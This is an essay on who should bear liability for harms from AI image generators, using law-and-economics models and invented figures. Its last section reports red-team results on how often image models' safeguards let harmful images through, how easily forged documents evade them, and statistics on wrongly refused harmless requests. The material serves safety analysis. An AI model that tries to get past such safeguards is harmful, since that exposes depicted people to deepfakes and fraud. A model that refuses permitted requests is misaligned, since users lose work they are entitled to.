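# Who Should Pay for Harm from AI-Generated Images: User, Deployer or Developer

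## The parties, the safeguards and the test for the cheapest cost avoider

An image generator is a program that makes a picture, or alters an existing photograph, in response to a written instruction (a prompt). Most people use one to make illustrations or tidy up their photographs, but a few want to hurt somebody. They may make a sexual deepfake, which is a sexual image of a real person made or altered with software without that person's consent. They may also fake a photograph of a politician, or an advert in which a well-known person appears to recommend a fraud. The victim has usually never dealt with the firms whose software made the image, so no contract settles who pays. The victim must instead rely on tort law, which lets someone who has suffered a wrong sue for damages, and on any special statute that applies.

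Four parties could pay for the harm. The user asks for the image. The deployer is the firm that builds a model into an app or platform. The developer trained the model. The host runs the service on which the image appears. One company can fill several of these roles.

Scholars of law and economics choose between the user, the deployer and the developer by looking at how the threat of paying damages affects behaviour. Damages come after the harm (hence "ex post liability", as opposed to rules that a firm must meet beforehand) and seldom undo it, but a party that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the next case. The standard advice is to charge the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm, or decide whether it is worth preventing, at the lowest cost. This advice applies only if the threat of paying changes what that party does. That condition is hard to meet with image generators,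 because the person who could most easily avoid the harm often can't be found or has no money.

### One image from training to posting

Suppose a user uploads a colleague's photograph to an editing app, asks for a sexual version and posts the result on a social network.

The developer acted first, perhaps a year earlier, when it trained the model on a huge collection of captioned pictures. It could have removed sexual pictures from the collection, which leaves a model poor at producing them. It could also have trained the model further so that certain requests produce no picture. These measures carry over into every app that uses the model. But the developer has to choose them before it knows who will ask for what, so a model trained without nudes is also a worse tool for a life-drawing teacher.

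The deployer receives the user's request, so its software can check the prompt and the uploaded photograph, refuse the job, or check the finished picture before the user gets it. The deployer also has the account holder's e-mail address, perhaps their payment card details, and a log of their requests. It can use those records to block the user and to tell a court who ordered the picture.

Only the user knows who the person in the photograph is, whether that person agreed, and what the picture is for. The user can prevent the harm by not requesting the picture. Once the picture exists, the host can remove the post, look for copies and suspend the poster. But it can rarely tell from a picture alone whether the person in it consented, so it often learns of the problem from a complaint, after some of the harm has happened.

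The colleague can do almost nothing to prevent the harm short of keeping every photograph off the internet. Economists call this a unilateral accident, one in which the victim cannot influence the expected harm. This makes the analysis easier, because there is no need to worry that generous compensation will make victims careless.

Knowledge and control come apart along this chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same pattern for AI in general. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them; deployers, often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the model for the setting where the harm occurs; users know best what they are about to do. They conclude that putting every duty on one party makes it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. Their typical user, however, is a regulated business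 such as a bank, which wants its AI to behave. Someone who sets out to make a sexual deepfake is not short of information. (A warning about words: the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user.)

How much any of these parties can do depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider sees every request and can block it, keep a log and change the safeguards quickly. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer can filter the training data, train the model before release and attach licence terms, but after release it cannot see how the model is used or recall the copies. Someone with modest skill can disable a safety filter that ships with the files, or train the model further on the pictures that the developer left out. When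 a user runs such a model at home, there is no deployer to check the requests. When a company builds an app on the same files, it sees the requests and can check them, as the provider of a hosted model can.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) traces the difficulty to the number of specialised roles behind a general-purpose model. The builder and buyer of a single-purpose system usually design it together and can foresee what may go wrong, but with general-purpose models the roles are harder to separate. Product law offers a rough solution by holding every party in the chain of commerce liable to the victim and letting them settle among themselves who ultimately pays. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose instead takes on the legal position of its provider.

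### Negligence, strict liability and the margin

Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it took less care than it should have. The best-known statement of how much care is required comes from a shipping case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying government flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. He would have found the leak if he had been aboard, and nearby tugs could have kept her afloat. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P times L.

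Hand did not say whether B and PL are totals or increments. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, read them as increments, the reading that makes economic sense. Let x be the level of care, c(x) its cost and d(x) the remaining expected harm. The best level of care for society minimizes c(x) + d(x). At that level c′(x) = −d′(x), so one more dollar of care removes exactly one dollar of expected harm. If a court compares totals instead, a cheap and effective first precaution can make a second one look justified even when the second costs far more than the harm it prevents.

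The comparison also depends on what the other parties have done. In *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, Feldman and Kim (2005) give an example in which the injurer can remove all of a $100 expected loss for $60, and the victim can remove half of it for $40. If neither acts, both are negligent, since $60 is less than $100 and $40 is less than $50. But if the victim has already spent the $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, and making the injurer spend $60 to remove it would be wasteful. A court could instead judge each party against what the other ought to have done, as most modern theory does, but Feldman and Kim argue that Hand went by what the other party actually did. This choice matters for image generators because a developer's extra training is worth far more if the deployer runs no filter than if it runs a good one.

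Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was. A firm under that rule has to do Hand's calculation itself, since it bears the cost of both care and accidents. With a single injurer and a victim who can do nothing to prevent the harm, strict liability and negligence lead to the same level of care, provided that courts set the standard correctly and damages match the harm. Victims bear the cost of accidents that were not worth preventing under negligence, while the injurer bears it under strict liability. The rules also differ in how much risky activity takes place. Schäfer and Schönenberger imagine an activity worth 100 to the injurer that needs 80 of precautions and still causes 30 of harm. Under negligence, the injurer takes the precautions, pays no damages and keeps 20, though society is 10 worse off. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable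 Risks* likewise argues that even a court that applies the Hand formula perfectly lets people push reasonable risks onto strangers, which leads to too many risky activities.

Product liability law borrows from both rules. A design defect is a fault in how the maker planned a product, and a plaintiff usually shows one by pointing to a safer design that was worth its cost. The risk-utility test compares the cost of that design, including any lost usefulness, with the harm it would have prevented. American law applied strict liability to design defects for several decades. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that this changed in 1998, when the American Law Institute's Third Restatement adopted the risk-utility test and brought design cases close to negligence. The Restatement is guidance for judges and has no official force, but it often works like a statute.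 For an image app, the safer design would be the same app with a better filter, and the parties would again argue about B and PL.

Section 230 is the American law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. It fits a host that merely displays a user's picture, but it fits a company whose model generated the picture less well, because the content then comes at least partly from the company.

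### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, defined the cheapest cost avoider in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) with a thought experiment. The cost of accidents falls on someone at random, who can then pay others to behave differently. The cheapest cost avoider is the party it would be most worthwhile to bribe. If bargaining were free, such deals would happen and it would hardly matter whom the law first held liable (the Coase theorem). The colleague in the photograph cannot make such a deal because nobody knows in advance whose picture a stranger will upload, so the court has to put the cost on the party who would have been paid to take the precaution.

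Two years later Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (the Spanish translation of their *Yale Law Journal* article on strict liability), proposed a different test. Under Hand's formula, a judge or jury weighs the cost of the accident against the cost of avoiding it. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court decide only which party was in the best position to weigh those costs and act on the result. Sometimes one party knows most and another can do most, and then the court has to compare their advantages. As Feldman and Kim point out, Hand found both the barge and the tug at fault without asking which could have prevented the sinking more cheaply.

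Choosing the wrong party to bear the loss costs money even when the accident does not happen. Calabresi and Hirschoff give the example of a $100 accident that the injurer could avoid for $5 and the victim for $50. If the victim's carelessness is a complete defence, the injurer may save the $5 and count on the victim to spend the $50, so avoiding the accident costs $45 more than necessary.

Catherine Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) applies the test to AI, taking medical products as a model because they face both federal regulation and lawsuits. Under her framework, courts would ask whether the user or the developer "is in the best position to mitigate or prevent harms" (quoted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship). For image apps, courts should also consider the deployer and the host.

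There is a serious case for holding only the user liable. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates error from malice. It argues that designing against error is often worthwhile, because one change by the maker spares every user constant care. Designing against malice often is not, because a user can refrain from malice without effort, while the maker faces an intelligent opponent who adapts to each safeguard. Richard Posner, another founder of law and economics, made a related objection to Calabresi in 1973, using the example of a rotary mower that strikes a stone. He argued that the operator can pick up the stones, and that holding the manufacturer liable removes the operator's reason to do so. But the operator is also the one who gets hurt, and so has a reason to be careful whatever the law says. The person who orders a sexual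 deepfake is not injured by it, so liability or the criminal law has to supply the whole deterrent, and whether it can is a quantitative question.

### An invented example

All the figures here are invented, including the filter's success rate, though researchers have measured what real filters achieve. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 photo edits a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Each harmful edit costs its victim $10,000, so the monthly loss is $10m. The deployer can run a filter that stops 80% of the harm and costs $0.7m a month, including the cost of wrongly blocking harmless edits. The developer can spend $1m a month on more careful training, which stops 60% of whatever harm remains.

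| Precautions in place | Cost of precautions | Harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Developer's training only | $1m | $4m | $5m |
| Deployer's filter only | $0.7m | $2m | $2.7m |
| Both | $1.7m | $0.8m | $2.5m |

The filter is better value than the training. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that the cost of a safety measure should be divided over all the accidents it prevents, and on that basis the filter costs $875 for each harmful image it stops. The training is still worth having, because it removes $1.2m of the $2m of harm left after the filter and costs $1m.

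The training passes the test only narrowly. If the filter stopped 85% of the harm, the training would save only $0.9m and would no longer be worth its price. Suppose someone also proposed human reviewers at a further $2m a month. The whole package would cost $3.7m against an original loss of $10m, but the reviewers could prevent at most the remaining $0.8m. A court that compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the reviewers were worth paying for.

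The user could refrain and lose only the satisfaction of having the image, worth $50 in this example. The filter costs $875 and the harm to the victim is $10,000, so by any ordinary reading of Calabresi's test the user is the cheapest cost avoider. But the user has only a 1% chance of being caught and, with $2,000 in assets, can pay no more than that. The expected payment is $20, which is less than the image is worth to the user, so the user goes ahead. The deployer's precaution is much more expensive, but a deployer that has to pay for the harm will buy it at once, since spending $0.7m saves it $8m. Liability therefore does not always change the behaviour of the party with the cheapest precaution.

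Lawyers call someone in the user's position judgment-proof: unable to pay the damages owed, or impossible to find. The usual remedy for defendants who often escape is to multiply the damages by the inverse of the chance of paying, so that if half the victims sue, each collects double. Here the multiplier would be 100 and the bill $1m, and the user would still have $2,000. Raising the chance of detection works better. Above 2.5% the expected payment passes $50 and this user stops. Detection depends largely on the account records that the deployer keeps, so how well liability works on the user is partly up to the deployer. (Economists have built formal models of when a maker should pay for harm that judgment-proof users do.)

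A user with little money also makes it harder to compensate the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reports on mock jurors and on "blame leakage" from the AI system to its user, who usually has less money than the deployer. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault for a $10,000 loss to our user and 40% to the deployer. If each pays only its own share, the victim collects $4,000 from the deployer and at most $2,000 from the user. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any party at fault, so the deployer could be made to pay the full $10,000. The paper favours this rule for negligent deployers and users of generative AI, and concludes that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault in an innocent deployer just to get the victim paid. It concedes that the rule could burden small firms.

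When it is worth making both firms liable, the way the law divides the loss between them matters. Suppose the developer and the deployer are each strictly liable for half. The deployer still runs the filter. But training would cost the developer $1m and cut its share of the loss only from $1m to $0.4m, so it does not train, even though training would prevent $1.2m of harm. Schäfer and Schönenberger show more generally that injurers who act independently and pay fixed fractions of the loss take too little care. Negligence works better here. If the deployer has taken due care and the developer skips worthwhile training, only the developer is at fault. It is then liable for the whole remaining $2m, or at least the $1.2m that training would have prevented, and either sum exceeds the cost of training. A contract can also solve the problem. A deployer liable for the whole loss would gain $1.2m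 from a better-trained model and could pay the developer $1m to make one, which is a practical example of Calabresi's bribe. If neither the court nor a contract reaches the developer, it has no financial reason to train, because it would bear the $1m cost and gain nothing from the harm prevented.

This analysis assumes that victims sue. If a single company owns both the model and the app and is strictly liable, it buys both the filter and the training when every victim sues. If only half sue, the filter still saves it $4m a month, but the training saves only $0.6m, so the company drops the training. If one victim in twenty sues, even the filter saves only $0.4m a month, less than the $0.7m it costs, so the company switches it off.

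## Hay and Spier's model: when a maker should pay for harm done by users

A person who owes $100,000 and has $30,000 will behave as though the debt were $30,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such people do risky things too often and take too little care when they do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $500 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 3% to 2%. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $1,000. But under strict liability, someone with $30,000 saves only $300 by taking it, so he won't take it.

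A negligence rule gives him a stronger incentive to take care. If the precaution is all the law requires, taking it frees him from liability, so he spends $500 to avoid an expected payment of $900. Shavell proves more generally that under negligence, some people who could not pay the full damages still take proper care, though the very poorest do not.

This helps little with someone who orders a sexual deepfake. Not ordering the image removes the whole risk under either rule, so negligence adds no extra incentive. The user in the last section's example is undeterred mainly because he has only a 1% chance of being caught.

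One remedy Shavell discusses is to extend liability to another party with a relationship to the injurer, as when the law makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. This reduces risk to the degree that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. It is less obvious whether the maker of a product is such a party.

### The model

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) appeared when victims of shootings were suing gun makers, mostly without success. In its model, many makers compete to sell a dangerous product. The maker spends x on the safety of each unit, and the user spends y on care. A unit injures a stranger with probability π(x, y), which falls as either of them spends more. An injury does d in harm to the stranger, and the user has wealth w. Makers can always pay for the harm. Buyers can see how safe a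 product is, but makers cannot see or control what buyers do with it.

A unit therefore costs society x + y + π(x, y)d, including the expected injury. Ideally, x and y would minimize this sum, and only people who valued the product at more than the sum would buy it.

A strict liability rule divides the damages between the maker and the user, who can't pay more than w. Competition drives the price down to x plus the maker's expected damages. The user pays that price, takes care at cost y, and expects to pay some damages too, so the user's full cost is x + y, plus π(x, y) times the total damages the two pay.

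If users can pay (w is at least d), making them alone liable, which Hay and Spier call consumer-only liability, gives the best possible outcome. Each user's full cost then equals the cost to society, so users take proper care, pay extra for a product that is safe enough, and don't buy a product that is worth less to them than it costs society. The maker adds safety features without the threat of a lawsuit because its customers want them.

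If users cannot pay in full, consumer-only liability fails on all of these counts. The user behaves as though an injury cost w, so he is careless, wants a cheap and dangerous product, and buys too much of it. Hay and Spier propose residual-manufacturer liability, under which the user pays what he can, w, and the maker pays the remaining d − w. Together they again pay d, which corrects the price, the number of units sold and the maker's spending on safety (given how careless users are). The user still takes too little care, but he would take even less if the maker paid for everything, since he would then have no reason to be careful. Hay and Spier prove that when users are alike, no other strict liability rule does better.

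As an invented example, suppose a unit costs $10 to make and has a 1% chance of doing $10,000 of harm, and its user has $2,000. Including expected harm, the unit costs society $110. Under consumer-only liability, the user pays $10 for it and expects to pay $20 in damages, so it seems to cost $30. Now suppose a $15 safety feature would halve the risk. It would save society $50 in expected harm but save the user only $10 in expected damages, so nobody buys it. Under residual-manufacturer liability, the price is $90 without the feature ($10 to make the unit plus $80 in expected damages) and $65 with it ($25 plus $40). The feature also cuts the user's own expected damages to $10. Every maker adds it, because one that left it out would have to charge more.

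### When users differ

The result depends on users being alike in wealth and in the harm they tend to do, though they may differ in how much they value the product. But if the more dangerous users also value the product most, residual-manufacturer liability can be very inefficient.

In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its users, 99% do no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each do $300 of harm, value it at $310.01, and cannot pay damages. Under consumer-only liability, the price is $10 and everybody buys. Each harmless user gains $2.99. Each harmful user gains $300.01 and does $300 of harm, a net benefit of one cent. For every 100 people, society is $296.02 better off.

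Under residual-manufacturer liability, the makers have to cover an average of $3 of harm per unit, so the price is $13. The harmless users stop buying because that is a cent more than they will pay. With only harmful users left, the price rises to $310, which they are still willing to pay. The benefit to society is then one cent per 100 people.

The price reflects the *average* harm per unit, but an efficient single price would reflect the *marginal* harm, meaning the harm done by people who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. In this example those people are all harmless, so the marginal harm is zero. If harmful users were more sensitive to price than harmless ones, a price based on the average would still be a bit too low, but residual-manufacturer liability would always be better than consumer-only liability. If harmful users are less sensitive, either rule may be better, and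 consumer-only liability looks better the more the harm is concentrated in a few people.

A second distortion arises when users differ in wealth and makers can't tell who is solvent. Under residual-manufacturer liability, a maker would like to charge insolvent buyers more, since it will have to pay for the harm they do. But an insolvent buyer can pretend to be solvent. Charging everyone the same price doesn't work either, because a rival can then attract the solvent buyers with a slightly safer product. Solvent buyers value the extra safety because, unlike insolvent buyers, they pay for accidents.

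Hay and Spier show that the market splits if there are enough insolvent buyers. Suppose an optimally safe unit costs $25 to make and an insolvent user can be expected to do $50 of harm with it. He pays $75 to cover both. Solvent buyers get a separate version that also costs $75, all of it spent on production, because any cheaper version would attract the insolvent buyers too. They therefore get far more safety than is worth paying for. This outcome is better than consumer-only liability only if the proportion of insolvent users is high enough.

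The first distortion matters more for image apps, where a few users do nearly all the deliberate harm and badly want the result. The second arises only if buyers will pay for safety because they fear being sued. An advertising agency worried about copying someone's work might do so, but people touching up holiday photographs don't choose an app for its safety features.

### Adding an abuse filter

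Two features of the $10 example make it a poor guide to image generators. It leaves out safety measures, because Hay and Spier set x and y to zero to isolate the effect on the number of units sold. It also counts the harmful user's $310.01 as a benefit to society, though few people would count the pleasure of making a sexual deepfake as a reason to allow it. Hay and Spier say the model covers intentional harm, because even criminals can avoid needless damage or look for something else to do, but they call the treatment of a criminal's gain "debatable" and leave the question open.

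The following extension is not in Hay and Spier's paper. Suppose a filter costs $1 per unit sold and blocks every harmful user but no harmless ones. The table gives the net benefit per 100 people, first with the harmful user's gain counted and then without it. Both calculations include the cost of making his unit and the harm he does.

| Rule | His gain counted | His gain not counted |
|---|---|---|
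| Consumer-only liability, no filter | +$296.02 | −$13.99 |
| Residual-manufacturer liability, no filter available | +$0.01 | −$310.00 |
| Residual-manufacturer liability, with the filter | +$197.01 | +$197.01 |

Leaving out the gain isn't enough to make residual-manufacturer liability the better rule. If no filter is available, it does worse than consumer-only liability, because only the harmful buyer stays in the market. It does better when makers can install a filter, because the price is then $11 and the 99 harmless users gain $1.99 each. Makers will install the filter under residual-manufacturer liability because they would otherwise have to charge $13. Under consumer-only liability no maker installs it, because a rival without a filter can sell for $10 and buyers don't care whether there is one.

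If the harmful user's gain does count, though, consumer-only liability is much better, because the filter costs $99 and prevents a net loss of only one cent. Much of the disagreement over the two rules depends on whether to count that gain.

A real filter will miss some harmful users. If it stops 80% of them, the makers pay for the harm done by the rest and charge about $11.60. The net benefit, not counting the harmful users' gain, is then $134.81. Even a filter that stopped only 34% of harmful users would keep the price just below the $12.99 at which harmless users leave.

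The same thing happens on a more realistic scale with the photo-editing service from the last section, where one edit in a thousand did $10,000 of harm. With no precautions, a company that had to pay for nearly all of that harm would add about $10 to the price of every edit. Many people would stop editing their holiday photographs, while the abuser, who valued his picture at $50, would carry on. Even with both the filter and the better training, the company would add about $2.50, which is a lot for something people are used to getting free. Of that, $0.80 would cover the harm that still gets through.

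### Control after the sale

Hay and Spier contrast employers, who can supervise their workers and dismiss a bad one, with makers, who "typically cannot control how their products are used after the sale". That is true of guns and lawnmowers, but the provider of a hosted image generator can refuse a request and, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, check who its customers are. Such a provider looks more like an employer, because it can act against a harmful user directly without raising the price for everybody.

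The assumption is largely true of open-weight models. Their developers cannot even trace misuse to its source, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains. The developer's x is limited to what it did before release, and a free download has no price to raise. Liability could still make the developer train more carefully or withhold the files.

Hay and Spier also assume that buyers can see how much the maker spent on safety, which is why the user can be the first to pay. This assumption fails even for hosted models. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a developer whose spending on accuracy is hidden from the user. In their model, only the threat of liability makes the developer spend anything, and charging the user is better only where it is essential to get him to check the AI's output. Their user is someone like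 a doctor or lawyer misled by a false answer, who wants to avoid the harm.

The same reasoning applies to image apps. If buyers can't see x, a maker has no reason to count the part of the damages that users pay. If the harm is $10,000 and the user pays $2,000, the maker will act as though the harm were $8,000. This error is modest, and it shrinks as users become poorer or harder to find.

### Negligence, taxes and compulsory insurance

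Hay and Spier ignore the cost of going to court and assume that victims always get paid. They accept that residual-manufacturer liability is worthwhile in practice only if the shortfall in what users can pay is big enough to justify the extra litigation, and that it could do harm if juries award too much.

Hay and Spier also consider a tax on each unit, set at the marginal harm, which would correct the number sold. In the $10 example the tax would be zero. But the government would need to work out the right tax for each market, and a flat tax gives the maker no reason to build a safer product. Hay and Spier suggest adding a negligence rule, under which makers pay if their safety features fall below an acceptable standard, or regulating the features directly. They see one advantage in liability over regulation, since makers probably know more than regulators about what can be changed.

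A negligence rule would also ease the pricing problem. If the photo-editing company escaped liability by running the filter and doing the training, it would pass on about $1.70 per edit instead of $2.50, and fewer harmless users would leave. Victims would bear the other $0.80. But the court would have to know which precautions were worth taking.

Compulsory insurance for users has the same problem as residual-manufacturer liability. If the insurer can't tell harmful buyers from harmless ones, it will charge each of them the average harm, $3 in the example, and the harmless ones will leave as before. The maker would have no incentive to improve the product either. A later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005), finds that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken it when they can't. Insurers can check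 whether a factory has sprinklers, but they can't check what a user intends to do with a photograph of a colleague.

Requiring people to have a minimum amount of money before they may do something risky is cruder still. Shavell's 1986 example is a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars of harm but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. Requiring $2m of assets would exclude owners who could easily cover the expected loss. The equivalent for an image app would be to require a $10,000 deposit from every student who wanted to make a poster. Criminal penalties can punish people who have no assets, but Shavell notes that they are expensive to impose, and they too depend on catching the offender.

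### How far up the chain, and the extension to platforms

Hay and Spier's model has one maker, but many harms involve several products. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people when he blew up the federal building in Oklahoma City with fertilizer and diesel fuel loaded into a rented truck. Hay and Spier end by asking whether the fertilizer company, the petrol station chain and the truck rental firm should all pay, but they don't answer the question.

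Shavell's condition for extending liability gives a partial answer because it requires some control over the injurer. A firm selling diesel to a passing driver has almost no control over what the driver does. The company running a hosted image generator has a good deal of control over its users, and the host where the picture appears has some, though less.

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, build that control into a model. A platform serves safe and harmful firms, such as honest and fraudulent advertisers, and the platform's users are the potential victims. The platform can raise the price it charges firms or spend money on detecting and blocking the harmful ones. Applying the model to an image app means treating the person requesting the picture as the advertiser and the person in the photograph as the victim. Hua and Spier say their basic analysis is the same when the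 harm falls on bystanders.

If the harmful firms can pay for the harm they do, the platform need not be liable. If they can't, what the platform should do depends on which firms leave first when the price rises. Let αb and αg be the benefits that harmful and safe firms get from each transaction, and θb and θg their chances of doing harm. The harmful firms leave first only if the damages they pay exceed (αb − αg)/(θb − θg). Below that threshold the safe firms leave first, as in Hay and Spier's $10 example, and the platform has to rely on blocking. Hua and Spier show that a platform with no liability then does no blocking.

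With the figures used for the photo app, the harmful user gets $50 from his picture and expects to pay $20. Suppose that a harmless edit is worth $5 and never does harm, while a harmful edit always does $10,000 of harm. The user's $20 is below the $45 threshold, so raising the price won't work. By Hua and Spier's formula, the best level of liability for the company is $9,955, which is $25 less than the $9,980 that the user leaves unpaid. The formula includes this reduction because a company bearing the full amount would ignore what blocked users lose and block too much. The reduction is trivial when the harm is this large compared with the abuser's gain, and there is no reason to make it if that gain doesn't count at all.

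Hua and Spier find that a platform that sometimes blocks safe customers by mistake should face at least as much liability as one that doesn't, because losing revenue with each mistake already inclines it to block too little. They find a weaker case for liability in online shops, where buyers can refuse to deal with a seller they distrust and the shop loses money when they do. Someone whose photograph a stranger has uploaded cannot refuse in this way.

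Competition between platforms can also reduce the amount of liability needed. In some cases, litigation may cost too much for liability to be worthwhile.

In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) use this research to argue against the broad immunity that American platforms have had since Section 230. They point to bad actors who can't pay, harms to people outside the platform, and automated monitoring that has made prevention feasible. They take seriously Congress's fear that liability would discourage companies from offering useful services, but think this risk should affect how much a platform pays and whether it is liable without fault, instead of ruling liability out.

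## What safeguards in hosted image generators stop and what they wrongly block

Developers and independent researchers have tested how well the automated monitoring that Spier and Van Loo rely on prevents harm. A hosted image generator usually has several safeguards, and each can let a harmful request through or refuse a harmless one. Refusals of harmless requests are part of the burden B in Hand's formula, along with the computing bill. A court deciding whether a better filter was worth the burden therefore needs both error rates.

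Many of the published figures come from system cards, reports in which developers describe a model's risks and their own tests of it. Those tests consist mostly of requests written to provoke errors, so they don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

### Training data and refusals

The developer's safeguards start with the training images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the version before the current one, reports that the company uses classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) to reduce explicit material in the data and also filters out some personal information. It gives no figure for how much harm either step prevents.

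The developer can also train a model to refuse. In ChatGPT, a chat model reads the request and may refuse it before the image generator runs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of the company's prompt and output checks with and without these refusals. The tests used conversations in which outside testers had tried to break the rules, synthetic conversations with the same aim, and text prompts meant to resemble real use.

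| Test set | Harmful output, checks only | Harmful output, refusals added | Harmless requests refused, checks only | Harmless requests refused, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Refusals added little protection because the other checks already blocked most harmful output. On the outside testers' erotic requests, adding refusals cut harmful output from 2.9% to 2.1% but raised wrong refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI doesn't explain why more harmful output got through on the realistic prompts than on the attacks.

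Developers can also train a model to answer a harmful request with a harmless picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares a standard mode with a "thinking" mode that has this training, along with extra reasoning and web search. In standard mode, 3,112 prompts designed to break the rules produced 685 violating images, or 22.0%. In thinking mode, repeated runs of the same prompts produced violating images 6.7% of the time.

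Most of that gain disappears once the prompt and image checks have run. The checks caught 96.1% of the violating images in standard mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode, so 0.87% of standard attempts and 0.84% of thinking attempts would have shown the user a violating image. Presumably the training mostly stops the obvious cases, which the checks would have caught anyway.

The photo-editing example assumed that the developer's training would stop 60% of the harm the deployer's filter missed. In OpenAI's test, the extra training stopped almost none of it. A developer could fairly argue that such training isn't worth $1m when the deployer runs good checks.

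### Checks on the prompt, the photograph and the result

The checks also overlap. In the standard-mode test, the image check caught 598 of the 685 violating images (87.3%) and the prompt check caught 529 (77.2%). Adding the prompt check to the image check caught only 60 more images. The prompt check can also save the provider the cost of generating an image it would then discard.

On a newer set of prompts, OpenAI found that the two Images 2.5 models would have shown users a violating image 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, against 1.64% for Images 2.0. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The stronger 2.5 model made an acceptable picture for 90.4% of political prompts, so the checks had little to block. For sexual prompts, it did so only 10.4% of the time, and the checks blocked 89.1% of the attempts. Nearly all the protection against sexual images therefore came from checks,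 which a deployer can also run.

Checking an uploaded photograph is harder because a photograph of a colleague, for example, is innocent in itself. In 2025 OpenAI built a classifier to tell whether an upload showed a realistic adult, a realistic child or neither, and at first it allowed no edits to realistic photographs of children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the children and 78% of the adults, but one in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, which is sensible, but this would have prevented some adults from editing pictures of themselves.

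This kind of classifier cannot tell whether a colleague shown in an image agreed to the edit. OpenAI accepts that only the target will recognize some bullying.

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well image generators consider a photograph and an editing instruction together. The study paired 660 pictures, half of them harmful, with nine instructions each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions, and a small OpenAI model, gpt-image-1-mini, refused 81.6%. Both relied mainly on the words of the instruction, and refused only 24.2% and 22.4% of requests, respectively, when the picture was harmful but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness.

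In the colleague's case the harm is in the words, so this weakness matters less. Both systems were also much stricter with sexual pictures than with other harmful ones. But Yang and colleagues counted only refusals, and did not check whether the edited pictures the systems returned were harmful.

Fake documents get past these safeguards much more easily. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11 generators 669 requests for images such as forged records, scam screens and diagrams giving dangerous instructions. The generators refused 2.45% on average, and the strictest, GPT Image 2, refused only 5.38%. Five off-the-shelf safety classifiers caught between 1.6% and 44% of a sample of the harmful images.

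Zhu and colleagues tested a better check. They asked a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, to judge images under a broad safety policy, and it caught 62.6% of the harmful ones. It caught 90.8% when it worked through specific questions about what each image would help someone do. Neither version flagged any of 200 harmless images, which is encouraging, but a check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless images could easily flag none in a sample of 200.

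Determined users sometimes get past every one of these safeguards.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If the 2025 rate of wrong refusals on realistic prompts, 0.7%, still held, the company would refuse about 28 million harmless requests a week.

The chat model's refusals alone would block 12 million harmless requests a week, because they raised the share of harmless requests refused from 0.4% to 0.7%. They also cut harmful output from 7.1% to 6.8%. If one request in a thousand is harmful, as in the photo-editing example, and the 0.3-point improvement applies to those requests, the refusals would stop an extra 12,000 harmful images a week, or one for every thousand harmless requests refused.

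If a safeguard wrongly refuses 1,000 requests for every harmful image it stops, whether that is too many depends on the harm. If each harmful image would do $10,000 of damage, the safeguard is worthwhile as long as a wrong refusal costs the user less than $10. It usually does, since people can reword the request or use another app. If the image is an unkind caricature that would do $100 of damage, the limit is 10 cents. The same safeguard can therefore be worthwhile for sexual deepfakes but not for political jokes.

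OpenAI's older DALL·E generators tried to block every picture of a public figure, but in 2025 the company began allowing pictures of adult public figures, who can opt out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, describes the change as a move from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm.

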